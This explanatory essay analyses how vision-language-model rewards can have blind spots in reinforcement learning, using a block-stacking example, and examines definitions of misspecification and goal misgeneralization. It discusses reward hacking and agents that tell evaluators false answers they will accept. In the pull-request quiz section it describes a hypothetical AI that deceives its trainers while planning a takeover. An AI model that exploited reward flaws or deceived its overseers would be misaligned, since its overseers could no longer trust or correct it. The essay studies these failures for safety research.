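# Reward blind spots as misspecification versus as goal underdetermination

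## How a vision-language model rewards an agent, and what it can fail to see

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a game, a physics simulator or a table with a robot arm on it, and from time to time it receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action from what it observes. Training changes the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, write the aim as a search for the policy $\pi$ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

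$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \geq 0} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number below one (usually just below) that makes earlier rewards count more than later ones. The designer's wishes enter the formula only through $r_t$, so if the reward leaves something out, no other term supplies it.

The training distribution is the range of situations an agent meets while it learns, such as different mazes, starting positions or objects on a table, and how often each one comes up. Deployment is the period after training, when people use the agent. It may include kinds of situations that training did not, which researchers call out of distribution. Good results in training don't guarantee good results in these situations, because no reward during training depended on how the agent acts in them.

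### A reward from a sentence and a picture

Supplying the reward is laborious for most tasks outside games. In robotics, according to Lee and colleagues, rewards usually come from people who label each attempt by hand or from formulas that engineers write and then tune through long trial and error. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that has to build a house in a simulated world. A person can see whether there is a house, but writing code to detect one from the simulator's internal variables is much harder, and an agent with thousands of possible goals would need thousands of such programs.

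A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images and text together, or scores how well they match. Instead of writing a reward function by hand, a designer can describe the task in one sentence and have the model score the agent against it. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid to kneel and to do the splits this way, using one sentence for each task.

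Their VLM was CLIP, which is a contrastive encoder. It consists of two neural networks, one for text and one for images, and each turns its input into a long list of numbers, a vector known as an embedding. CLIP's developers trained the two networks together on captioned images, so that an image and its own caption give vectors that point in similar directions, while an image and somebody else's caption give vectors that point further apart. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If $l$ is the task sentence, $s$ the state of the environment and $\psi(s)$ the picture that the simulator renders of that state, then

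$$R(s) = \frac{\mathrm{CLIP}_L(l) \cdot \mathrm{CLIP}_I(\psi(s))}{\|\mathrm{CLIP}_L(l)\| \; \|\mathrm{CLIP}_I(\psi(s))\|}$$

where $\mathrm{CLIP}_L$ is the text network and $\mathrm{CLIP}_I$ the image network. The system embeds the sentence once. After that it renders each state the agent reaches, embeds the picture, computes the cosine and hands the number to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which uses it exactly as it would use a hand-written reward. CLIP itself does not change during any of this.

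In *VLM-RM*, a plain-language account of the same work, Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) call this basic scheme a toy model of a wider practice, in which one pretrained model oversees the training of another. They are careful not to propose it on its own as a way to align powerful AI. Treating it as a toy model seems right, and is a good reason to study its faults even for readers who aren't interested in training humanoids to kneel.

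The formula remains in use. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) gives it as the usual VLM reward in a paper on autonomous driving, and experiments in *VLM-AR3L* (2026) use the raw cosine as a reward at every step. Others build on it. *MARVL* (2026), which calls VLM rewards a "rapidly growing direction", adds the CLIP score to a separate task reward, often one that is 1 on success and 0 otherwise:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \rho \, r_t^{\text{vlm}}$$

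The weight $\rho$ balances the task reward and the VLM reward in the sum. If the task reward is trustworthy, a fault in the VLM reward may do little damage, because the task reward can still separate a good outcome from a bad one. Faults are more worrying when the VLM reward is the agent's only reward, which is also when people most want to use one.

Baumli and colleagues turn the similarity into a yes-or-no reward. They compare the current picture with the task sentence and with a set of other task sentences, and convert the similarities into a probability that the picture shows the intended goal:

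$$p = \frac{\exp\big(f(o) \cdot g(l)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{l'} \exp\big(f(o) \cdot g(l')/\tau\big)}$$

Here $f(o)$ is the embedding of the image, $g(l)$ is the embedding of the sentence, and $\tau$ is a setting that controls how sharply the probability is concentrated on the best match. The agent receives a reward of 1 if $p$ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, and a reward of 1 ends the episode. So if the agent first reaches an outcome that the VLM misclassifies as the goal, it receives the full reward and the episode ends before it can reach the actual goal.

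A generative judge, a VLM that writes out a score or verdict, can also replace the contrastive encoder, which compares two vectors. In *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a robot policy practises inside a learned video model that predicts what the camera would show after each action. GPT-4o then takes the predicted frames and returns 1 if the robot has completed the task and 0 if it has not. Lee and colleagues trained models that take a video of a whole attempt and score its progress from 1 to 5. A judge with only two or five possible scores necessarily gives many different outcomes the same score.

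### Ties between outcomes

Suppose the designer prefers outcome $a$ to outcome $b$. The reward has a blind spot if, for the task sentence in use, $R(a) = R(b)$. The unintended outcome $b$ is then called a confusable alternative to $a$. For example, a reward for "red block on blue block" may have the same value when the blue block is on the red one. The definition depends on the designer's preference, so a reward that does not depend on the colour of the tablecloth has no blind spot there if the designer does not care about that colour.

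The cosine formula shows where ties can come from. Scale all the vectors to length one, and write $u_a$ and $u_b$ for the two pictures and $t$ for the sentence. Then

$$R(a) - R(b) = (u_a - u_b) \cdot t$$

This difference can vanish in three ways. The two pictures may be identical, for instance because the thing that matters is out of the camera's view. The pictures may differ, but the encoder may give them the same vector. Or the vectors may differ only in a direction at right angles to $t$, so comparing them with the sentence discards the information. A better camera can fix only the first problem. The other two remain real possibilities. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) reports that contrastive encoders still distinguish left from right at near-chance accuracy. A search for a dog to the left of a sofa returns pictures with the dog on either side.

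Scores have many decimal places, so exact ties will be rare. But training depends on whether the difference is large enough, and favors the intended outcome reliably enough, to move the policy. If the intended outcome scores a thousandth higher under one lighting condition and a thousandth lower under another, the scores are effectively tied. A reward that consistently scored the wrong outcome higher would have a different and worse fault.

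Even when a VLM scores two outcomes the same, discounting can make training favour the one the agent can reach sooner. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 only on reaching either outcome, the episode then ends, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the intended outcome takes thirty steps and the confusable alternative takes twenty, they are worth about 0.74 and 0.82 at the start, so training will favour the wrong one. If the step counts were swapped, the same reward would train the right behaviour, but only because the intended outcome was quicker to reach. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a 2022 definition under which a proxy reward is hackable if it ranks some policy strictly above another that is truly better. Scoring the two outcomes equally is not enough to make the reward hackable in this sense, but it becomes hackable when the wrong outcome is also quicker to reach.

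This problem also arises outside vision. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey mostly about language models, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe every evaluator as a lossy compression of what its designers want. Different behaviours end up with the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may earn equal marks. The survey calls places where true value drops while the score stays high "blind spots".

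### Two questions and four cases

What an agent learns depends on the situations it encounters as well as on any blind spot in its reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" require the same moves in most mazes. A maze with the cheese elsewhere is a distinguishing situation, one where the intended goal and a rival goal lead to different behaviour.

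Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in situations that distinguish between goals, but acknowledge that in practice it may be misspecified there. Without that assumption, whether the reward differs between two goals is a separate question from whether training includes situations that distinguish them.

| | Training contains distinguishing situations | Training contains none |
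|---|---|---|
| The reward differs between the goals | Training teaches the intended goal | Ordinary goal misgeneralization |
| The reward is the same for both goals | Exploited blind spot | Untested blind spot |

When training teaches the goal, the mouse sometimes finds the corner empty, earns nothing for going there, and learns to look for cheese. One or two such mazes are not enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share $\alpha$ of the training mazes distinguish reaching the cheese from reaching the corner. A mouse that always heads for the corner then loses at most $\alpha$ in average return. If training stops once the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average return, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, training can end with a mouse that still heads for the corner. The table's columns are therefore two ends of a scale.

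In ordinary goal misgeneralization, the reward would have corrected the mouse, but training never included a situation in which it could. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) defines the failure as an agent competently pursuing an unintended goal in new situations even though the feedback in training was correct. The definition requires competence, so a mouse that keeps running into walls in a new maze has failed in some other way.

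An exploited blind spot is a clear case of misspecification, meaning that the agent is rewarded for behaviour the designer did not want. Wang and colleagues put it more formally as a proxy that fails to preserve the order of preference among outcomes. The agent reaches the confusable alternative during training, receives the reward, and does it again. The table's lower left cell makes this exploitation possible but not certain. An agent that found the intended outcome first might stay with it, since both outcomes earn the same reward.

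When a blind spot is untested, the confusable alternative never occurs in training. Every reward the agent receives is for something the designer wanted, so a person who checked them all would find no mistake. But several goals fit everything the agent was rewarded for. This is goal underdetermination, and it also occurs in ordinary goal misgeneralization. Inductive bias decides between the goals. It is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution among those that fit its training equally well. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes Mitchell's definition of bias as any basis for choosing one generalization over another, besides consistency with the training examples. Mitchell argues that consistency alone is never enough to choose.

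Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the example of fitting a very high-order polynomial to points on a straight line. Many wiggly curves fit the points as well as the line does, but a penalty on the higher-order terms makes the fitting procedure return the line. Somebody chose that penalty, but *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the bias in deep learning is often implicit, meaning that nobody designed the algorithm to have it and researchers have to work out afterwards what it is. Shah and colleagues add that a network's random starting values can also affect the result. Predicting from an agent's training history which goal it will pursue in new situations is still a research problem, which *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies with agents in mazes.

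The two cases in the right-hand column are indistinguishable during training. If one reward would separate the goals and another would not, but both give the same numbers in every situation that training contains, then the same agent with the same random start learns the same policy from either. If someone then adds a training situation that distinguishes the goals, the first reward will correct the agent, but the second will reward both outcomes, and the agent can exploit a blind spot that was previously untested.

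Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove something close to this for agents that answer questions. An agent may learn to report what it believes or to give whatever answer its evaluators would judge true. The two agree as long as the evaluators are right. No training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, one that reports what it believes, even if all the feedback in training is correct.

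Existing definitions differ on how to classify a blind spot that training never exposes. Rocamonde and colleagues would call a reward misspecified if the VLM generalizes poorly from the task sentence, whether or not training exposes the error. Shah and colleagues' definition depends on the feedback the agent actually received, which was correct in this case.

The more practical question is whether exploited or untested blind spots are the greater threat to behaviour out of distribution. When an agent exploits a blind spot, the reward reinforces the wrong behaviour each time, and the agent carries that habit into deployment. But a person who watches recordings of the training can catch the exploit. If the blind spot is untested, the recordings show no sign of it. The agent may still have learned the intended goal, but how likely that is depends on its inductive bias, which people can't determine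 by inspecting the reward.

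## One blind reward in two training worlds

The same blind spot in a reward can be exploited in one training world and untested in another. In an invented example, a robot arm works at a table with one red block and one blue block, and the task sentence is "red block on blue block". The episode ends with a reward of 1 as soon as either block rests on the other. Everything else earns 0. Every finished stack earns the reward and no unfinished stack does, so the reward's only blind spot is the order of the blocks.

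### World A: both blocks move

In World A the arm can lift either block. It starts close to the blue one, so it can build the reverse stack, blue on red, in 3 steps, while the intended stack takes 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.590 \;\text{ (red on blue)} \qquad\qquad 0.9^3 = 0.729 \;\text{ (blue on red)}$$

The best policy therefore builds the wrong stack every time. If the episode instead continued, with a reward of 1 at every step from completion onwards, both returns would be ten times as large, 5.90 and 7.29, and the wrong stack would still have the higher return.

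That ratio, 0.81, also determines how much the reward has to change to fix the problem. Suppose engineers switch to a VLM that is slightly sensitive to the order, so that the reverse stack earns 0.9 instead of 1. The new reward ranks the two outcomes correctly, but the reverse stack still returns 0.9 × 0.729 ≈ 0.656, more than the intended stack's 0.590, so the best policy doesn't change. The intended stack is worth its two extra steps only if the reverse stack earns less than 0.81. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold would be about 0.98, so a much smaller correction would be enough.

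### How agents break ties

Now suppose that both stacks take 5 steps, so their returns are exactly equal. Even then, the agent rarely builds each of them half the time. If the designers subtract a small penalty for effort, as people often do with robots, a slightly heavier red block is enough to determine which stack the agent builds. Without that penalty, luck early in training can determine it.

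Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out why. Let $p_i$ be the probability that an attempt ends in outcome $i$, and let $a_i$ be that outcome's advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward the agent currently gets. In an idealised form of training, where the agent follows the exact gradient of its expected reward, the odds between two outcomes change at the rate

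$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

If the two rewards are equal, so are the two advantages, and the right-hand side becomes $(p_i - p_j)\,a$. As long as some attempts still fail, $a$ is positive, and the more common outcome increases its lead. Suppose both stacks earn the same reward, and an untrained arm builds the reverse stack in 30% of attempts, builds the intended stack in 20% and fails in the other 50%. When failures have fallen to 1%, the equation gives 82% for the reverse stack and 17% for the intended one.

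Sinha and colleagues call this collapse onto one outcome inevitable, which is a little strong for exact ties. The advantage shrinks as failures disappear, so the drift keeps slowing, and an agent that never failed would not drift at all under this equation. Their experiments do show the effect, though. On a grid with four equally good regions, a standard algorithm put most of its attempts into one of them, even with a bonus for acting randomly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar narrowing with pass-or-fail rewards. For each of eight random starting models, the share of valid outputs approached 1 while their variety fell towards zero.

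As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurs, which makes the agent produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. This suits tasks like drug design, where every good answer is welcome, but in the block example the agent would build the wrong stack half the time.

An agent can also settle on the lower-reward option by chance. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to choose between an option that always gave a reward of 1 and an option that always gave 0. Algorithms of this type subtract a number, the baseline, from each reward before they update the policy. With a baseline of −1, even the reward of 0 becomes positive, so whatever the agent tries becomes more likely. In 100 runs at each of three learning speeds, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs settled on the option that gave 0. A baseline of −1 is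 a poor choice, and with a more typical one in a similar problem with three options, the plotted runs all reached the best option. Still, if chance can outweigh the difference between 1 and 0, it can outweigh the smaller difference between 0.729 and 0.590, so some agents trained in World A may build the intended stack simply because they found it first.

Many systems start from a pretrained policy and penalise the agent for moving away from it. According to a standard result that *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, the best policy is then

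$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $y$ is a complete attempt, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If two attempts earn the same return, they have the same exponential factor, so their relative odds stay as they were under $\pi_0$. The penalty prevents the collapse, but it also preserves any preference for the wrong stack that the agent started with. With the unequal returns of World A and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of choosing the wrong stack over the right one rise by a factor of about four.

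### World B: the blue block cannot move

In World B, a screw holds the blue block to the centre of the table. The arm can lift only the red block, so it can build only the intended stack. That takes 5 steps and returns 0.590, as before. The reward is the same as in World A and has the same blind spot, but now the arm can earn it only by building a correct stack.

An agent could earn this same 0.590 by pursuing any of several goals. Those goals would produce different behaviour in a new scene where both blocks are loose, the reverse stack is quicker to build, and the red block is in the centre.

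| Goal that fits all of World B | Behaviour when both blocks are loose |
|---|---|
| Put red on blue | Builds the intended stack |
| Stack whatever moves | Builds the reverse stack, since both blocks now move and this way is quicker |
| Cover the fixed block | Has no fixed block to cover. An agent that identified it by colour puts red on blue, and one that identified it by its place in the centre puts blue on red |
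| Reach any picture that earns 1 | Builds the reverse stack, which is quicker |

An agent that has only memorised a sequence of arm movements has none of these goals and will probably grasp at empty air in the new scene.

Agents do learn such rival goals without being rewarded for them as such. In the maze experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, some mice failed to find the cheese when it was not in the corner. The researchers scored these mice with a second reward, not used in training, for reaching the corner. Judging by those scores, the mice could still find their way and were heading for the corner. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern in CoinRun, a platform game in which touching a coin earns the agent 10 points and ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.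 When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. The CoinRun reward had no blind spot, but as in World B, nothing in training could separate the two goals.

### Why repairing the reward changes nothing in World B

Suppose the engineers discover the blind spot and write a perfect reward, which is 1 for red on blue and 0 for blue on red. If they then retrain the agent in World B, the new agent will be exactly the same as the old one.

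A transition is one step of experience, consisting of a state $s$, an action $a$ and the next state $s'$. Let $\theta_k$ be the agent's parameters after $k$ steps of training, and $D_k$ the record of all transitions and rewards so far. The seed $\omega$ fixes the starting parameters and every random draw, both the agent's and the environment's. The proof compares two training runs that use the same algorithm and seed but different rewards, $R$ and $R'$. The two rewards agree on every transition the agent visits in training and on when an episode ends.

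1. At the start, $\theta_0$ is the same in both runs because it depends only on $\omega$, and both records are empty.
2. Suppose the runs match up to step $k$. The agent then has the same observation, the same action probabilities and the same random draw, so it takes the same action.
3. The environment moves to the same next state, because the reward plays no part in its physics.
4. The agent has now visited this transition, so $R$ and $R'$ give the same number for it. The records $D_{k+1}$ match.
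5. The algorithm computes $\theta_{k+1}$ from the old parameters, the record and the seed. All three match, so the new parameters match too, and the argument returns to the second step with $k+1$ in place of $k$.

The last step relies on an ordinary property of learning algorithms, which is that the algorithm computes the next parameters deterministically from the past parameters, actions and rewards. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) uses this property in a proof.

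In World B, the blind reward and the perfect one differ only on transitions that complete the reverse stack, which the screw prevents. The two rewards therefore train identical agents from any given seed, and no test of the finished agents could reveal which reward had trained them. Repairing the reward helps only if the engineers also loosen the screw in some training scenes or let the agent keep learning after deployment.

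In World A, the same two runs match only until the arm first builds a reverse stack. The blind reward for that stack is 1 and the perfect reward is 0, so the agents can diverge from then on. Under the perfect reward, the best policy builds the intended stack, for a return of 0.590.

Friedl and colleagues show that correct feedback in training cannot guarantee an honest agent, which corresponds to World B. They also prove a theorem that corresponds to World A. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, then every agent capable enough to earn the best possible marks from the evaluator in all circumstances will give the answers the evaluator would accept, even when they are false. This failure is possible without learnable mistakes in training, but they make it certain. It is certain only under perfect optimisation, so an agent in World A that got stuck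 on the intended stack by luck would avoid it.

Friedl and colleagues place a looser condition on rival goals than the proof above does, requiring only that the two goals have the same best policies in every training situation. Two rewards that meet this condition can still train different agents. For example, a reward that adds a small bonus for moving the red block closer to the blue one may have the same best policy in World B as the original, but the agent may learn much faster from it.

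### Limits of the argument

The two rewards have to agree on everything the algorithm scores, which is usually but not always what the agent has done. Rocamonde and colleagues compute the CLIP reward only for pictures stored from the agent's own experience, so a picture of something that never happened does not affect training. But the World-Gymnast system trains its policy on frames that a video model predicts. If such a model of World B sometimes showed the blue block coming off the table, the agent could be rewarded for a reverse stack that is impossible on the real table.

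Real scores are also continuous, so replacing one version of CLIP with another would change the score of almost every picture at least slightly, including pictures of the correct stack. The two runs would then no longer match exactly. These small differences would mostly act like a change of seed. They would teach the agent nothing about the order of the blocks, because no picture of the wrong order ever gets a score. But a change in scores can also make a task easier or harder to learn. Rocamonde and colleagues tried to train a simulated car to reach the top of a hill. With the standard, rather abstract graphics, the CLIP reward peaked in roughly the right place but rose and fell unhelpfully elsewhere, and training failed. When they drew the hill and car with realistic textures and adjusted the reward to ignore irrelevant parts of the image, the car reached the top every time in most of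 their settings. So a better VLM might well improve an agent in World B by making the task easier to learn, but the agent's choice between the rival goals would still depend on its inductive bias.

Exploration complicates the division between the two worlds, because the proof depends on which transitions the agent visits, not on whether the others are impossible or merely untried. Suppose both blocks are loose, but the red block stands behind an obstacle, so that an arm that is still learning builds the reverse stack in only one attempt in a thousand. The chance that it never does so in a thousand attempts is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. In those runs, a perfect reward would have trained the same agent as the blind one, and the reverse stack is an untested confusable alternative, just as in World B. The chance of discovering the alternative can also fall as training goes on, because an agent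 that has settled on the intended stack tries fewer other things, which is the narrowing that Sinha and colleagues describe.

With a sound reward, more exploration is a natural response to this. Chung and colleagues prove that in simple choice problems an agent will find the best option if every option keeps a large enough probability of being tried. But in World A the wrong stack is the best option according to the blind reward, so more exploration makes the agent more likely to find the exploit and stick to it. The engineers can at least see that happen, and from then on repairing the reward has an effect.

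### Which rewards the data can tell apart

Research on inverse reinforcement learning studies the reverse problem, in which an observer tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two reasons why the answer is never unique. The first is that doubling every reward, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment, so this ambiguity is harmless. The second, which they call experimental unidentifiability, arises when two rewards have the same best behaviour in the environment at hand but would have different ones in another. Langosco and colleagues point out that this second kind of ambiguity can also lead to goal misgeneralization.

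Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, calculate how much ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. A learner that knows the exact return of every trajectory possible from the starting states can still recover the reward only up to two kinds of change. The first is a bonus for some states that later deductions cancel out over the whole trajectory. The second is what they call a mask, a set of transitions on which the reward may take any value. Here the mask covers every transition the agent can't reach, which in World B includes every transition that completes a reverse stack. The blind reward and the perfect one differ only on transitions in this mask, so a learner couldn't tell them apart with any amount of data from World B. Skalse and colleagues conclude that if the reachable states in deployment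 are very different from those in training, no guarantee is possible and the learned reward depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias. Their theorems are about algorithms that produce an explicit reward function, so applying them to whatever goal a trained policy has is an analogy, though it seems a close one.

A person can test which goal a World B agent has learned by loosening the blue block and watching what the agent builds. The test works if the reverse stack is quicker to build, because an agent that stacks whatever moves will then build it. If the intended stack is quicker, the same agent will look obedient. Amin and Singh use a similar method on an agent that always walks to one square of a maze, x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a second square, y, that lies on the way. They move the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes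 to y. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid with rewards from 0 to 10, the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 on some square. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that if an agent's choices include a certain kind of randomness, its behaviour in sufficiently different environments reveals its reward except for a constant.

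Without such tests, inferring a reward from behaviour is unreliable. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a reward inferred in one environment may lead to the wrong behaviour in another, however slightly the physics differ, because behaviour depends only on average rewards. Suppose a certain grip succeeds half the time. Rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure average 0.5, but so do −99 for success and 100 for failure, and both explain the same behaviour. If the grip later succeeds nine times in ten, the averages become 0.9 and −79.1, and the two rewards lead to opposite choices about whether to use it. An agent in training has more information about the reward than someone observing its behaviour, because it receives separate rewards for success and failure.

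### Two instructions with swapped nouns

So far the robot has had one task. Many robots take an instruction as part of their input, so suppose that half the episodes come with the sentence "red block on blue block" and half with "blue block on red block". Suppose also that the VLM gives both sentences the same score in every state.

One training run tries to teach obedience, so the VLM scores each episode against the sentence that the agent received. A second run tries to teach the reverse, so the VLM scores each episode against the opposite sentence. By the proof above, all the scores are equal, so the two runs produce the same agent. If the agent does pay attention to word order, it must have learned this from another source, such as pretraining on text or human demonstrations.

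In World A, paying attention to word order lowers the agent's reward. An obedient agent earns 0.590 on one instruction and 0.729 on the other, for an average of 0.660, while an agent that always builds the quicker stack earns 0.729. In a version of World B where the screw always holds whichever block the sentence names second, every reward is correct and the agent appears to follow instructions perfectly, but it could be looking for the screw instead of reading the sentence.

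A pretrained policy may already be somewhat sensitive to word order. Suppose it follows either instruction 90% of the time, and training in World A penalises departures from this pretrained policy with $\beta = 0.1$, as in the formula given earlier. For "red block on blue block", the odds of building the right stack fall from 9:1 to about 2.25:1, so the best policy under this penalty obeys 69% of the time. If the designers halve $\beta$, it obeys only 36% of the time. For "blue block on red block", training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises obedience from 90% to 97%. A tester who tried only this instruction would conclude that training had made the robot more obedient.

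## Whether a reward that errs only on unseen situations counts as misspecified

The blind reward in World B would give 1 to the reverse stack, but this fault never affects training because the screw stops the arm from building it. Researchers disagree about whether to call such a reward misspecified, mainly because some judge a reward by every value it could give and others only by the values the agent received.

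Much of this debate uses the terms outer misalignment, a mismatch between the reward and what the designers want, and inner misalignment, a mismatch between the reward and the goal the agent learns. Researchers often treat them as near-synonyms for misspecification and goal misgeneralization, respectively.

### The pull-request quiz

In 2023 Rohin Shah published a quiz that shows how easy it is to misapply these labels. In the first scenario, developers train an AI to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, from conversations about what the program should do. Programmers check each one and merge it into the program if it is useful, which earns the AI a reward. During training the programmers always judge correctly. Once deployed, the AI builds farms where people have to spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless print statements.

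The second scenario is the same, except that the AI noticed it was in training and wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Shah presented both scenarios to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. A majority called the first outer misalignment, and almost everyone called the second inner misalignment. These answers are inconsistent, because the second scenario is the first with more information. If the extra detail makes the case definitely inner, then the first scenario, which leaves that detail open, is either inner or ambiguous.

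A researcher could defend these answers by saying that the first scenario is probably, but not certainly, outer misalignment, because hidden deception is unlikely. Shah doubted that this explained the answers, since he expected most researchers to find the deception fairly likely. One of his guesses was that people respond to how a scenario is described, so that a story about the training process sounds outer and a story about the AI's reasoning sounds inner. The researchers changed their minds quickly once they discussed the quiz, so it is better evidence that first impressions are unreliable than that researchers deeply disagree.

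### Judging by objective, by feedback or by cause

Shah considers several ways to make the labels consistent, and they give different verdicts on an untested blind spot.

One way to decide whether such a reward is misspecified is to compare objectives. Shah and colleagues distinguish the ideal objective, which the designers want, the design objective, which they build into the system, and the revealed objective, which best describes how the system behaves. Outer misalignment is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and inner misalignment is a gap between the design and revealed objectives. In the quiz, however, the design objective could be how well a pull request implements the feature or how likely a programmer is to merge it. Every reward in training fits both. The two differ only on the farm, so choosing between them requires deciding what reward the programmers "would have"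 given there.

Anyone can find the value a VLM reward gives an unseen situation by rendering a picture of it and computing the score. In the block example, the reverse stack scores 1. If the score is the design objective, the design is wrong, and an agent that builds the reverse stack in a new scene has an outer failure. But a designer could object that the objective was the sentence "red block on blue block" and that the VLM was only a way to measure whether it was met. That sentence describes exactly what the designer wanted, so the same failure would be inner.

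Another way to classify a failure is to look only at the feedback the agent received. If some of it was bad, the failure is outer, and if all of it was good but the agent generalized badly, the failure is inner. The World B agent earned 1 only for correct stacks, so on this reading the reward is not misspecified and the failure is inner.

That verdict depends on what counts as good feedback. If good feedback means rewarding good actions, both quiz scenarios are inner misalignment. If it means rewarding good actions done for good reasons, the second scenario becomes outer misalignment, because the programmers rewarded work that the AI did to deceive them, and the first becomes ambiguous. By this stricter standard, World B's feedback is bad whenever the arm stacks the red block only because it is the block that moves. A reward computed from a picture of the finished stack cannot meet this standard,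 because the picture is the same whatever the arm's reason.

Mixed cases are awkward for this approach. Suppose both blocks are loose and an arm builds the reverse stack once in a thousand attempts, earning a single wrong reward. It seems odd to blame that one reward for everything the arm does later, but there is no obvious number of wrong rewards at which the blame should begin.

In *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), Richard Ngo suggests asking instead whether incorrect training rewards or inductive bias mainly caused the misbehaviour. He proposes measuring how much the designers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent it. If correcting a few rewards would have been enough, the failure is clearly outer misalignment. For the arm with one wrong reward in a thousand, engineers could repeat the training with that reward set to 0, from several seeds, and see whether the final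 behaviour changes. In World B they have no wrong reward to correct, so the failure is attributed to inductive bias. Ngo calls this only a rough classification, because rewards and inductive bias both contribute to everything an agent does.

### Definitions that need a reward for the new situation

Ngo starts from a different scheme, which does need the reward's value in the new situation. If an agent acts competently but undesirably there, the failure counts as misspecification if the original reward function would score the behavior highly, and as goal misgeneralization if the score would be low.

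Langosco and colleagues give a formal definition along the same lines. To say what it means for a policy to pursue a goal at all, they compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the policy did:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\, \eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\, \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

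$p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of the trajectory if it came from an agent pursuing some reward $R$, averaged over possible rewards weighted by their prior plausibility $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$. $p_{\text{dev}}$ is the probability if it came from a "device", a policy $d$ that follows its rule without pursuing anything. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average over its trajectories there.

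The first condition creates a problem when the reward is blind. Suppose a World B agent builds the reverse stack when both blocks are loose and that stack is quicker. The agent now earns 0.729, the highest return available, if it trained on the blind reward and 0 if it trained on the perfect one, so only in the second case has it undergone goal misgeneralization. But the two rewards train identical agents in World B, so the definition labels the same agent differently depending on a number that nobody computed during its training.

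Shah and colleagues' informal account avoids this because it relies on correct feedback in training, which both agents had. Their formal version is less clear. It requires that the agent could achieve the intended goal in the new situation but behaves consistently with some other goal. It takes the intended goal from the scoring function used in training. If that function has a blind spot that covers the reverse stack, the reverse stack is consistent with it, so the formal version excludes a case that the informal one includes.

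In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Evan Hubinger (2020) calls an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, with perfect training and infinite data, is trying to do what people want. He explains in a footnote that the model must perform optimally on all the data it ever encounters, which for reinforcement learning means the best policy in the environment the agent actually experiences. If the blue block stays screwed down for the arm's whole working life, the blind reward seems to be outer aligned, since the best policy there builds the right stack. If the arm ever encounters loose blocks and can build the reverse stack at least as quickly, some optimal policy builds that wrong stack, so the reward is not outer aligned.

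The table applies these tests to the World B agent that builds the reverse stack in the new scene.

| What the test looks at | Verdict if the reward was blind | Verdict if the reward was perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the new scene | Misspecification | Goal misgeneralization |
| Feedback in training | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization |
| Main cause of the behaviour | Inductive bias | Inductive bias |
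| Best policies over everything the agent meets | Misspecification | The reward is sound, so the agent is at fault |

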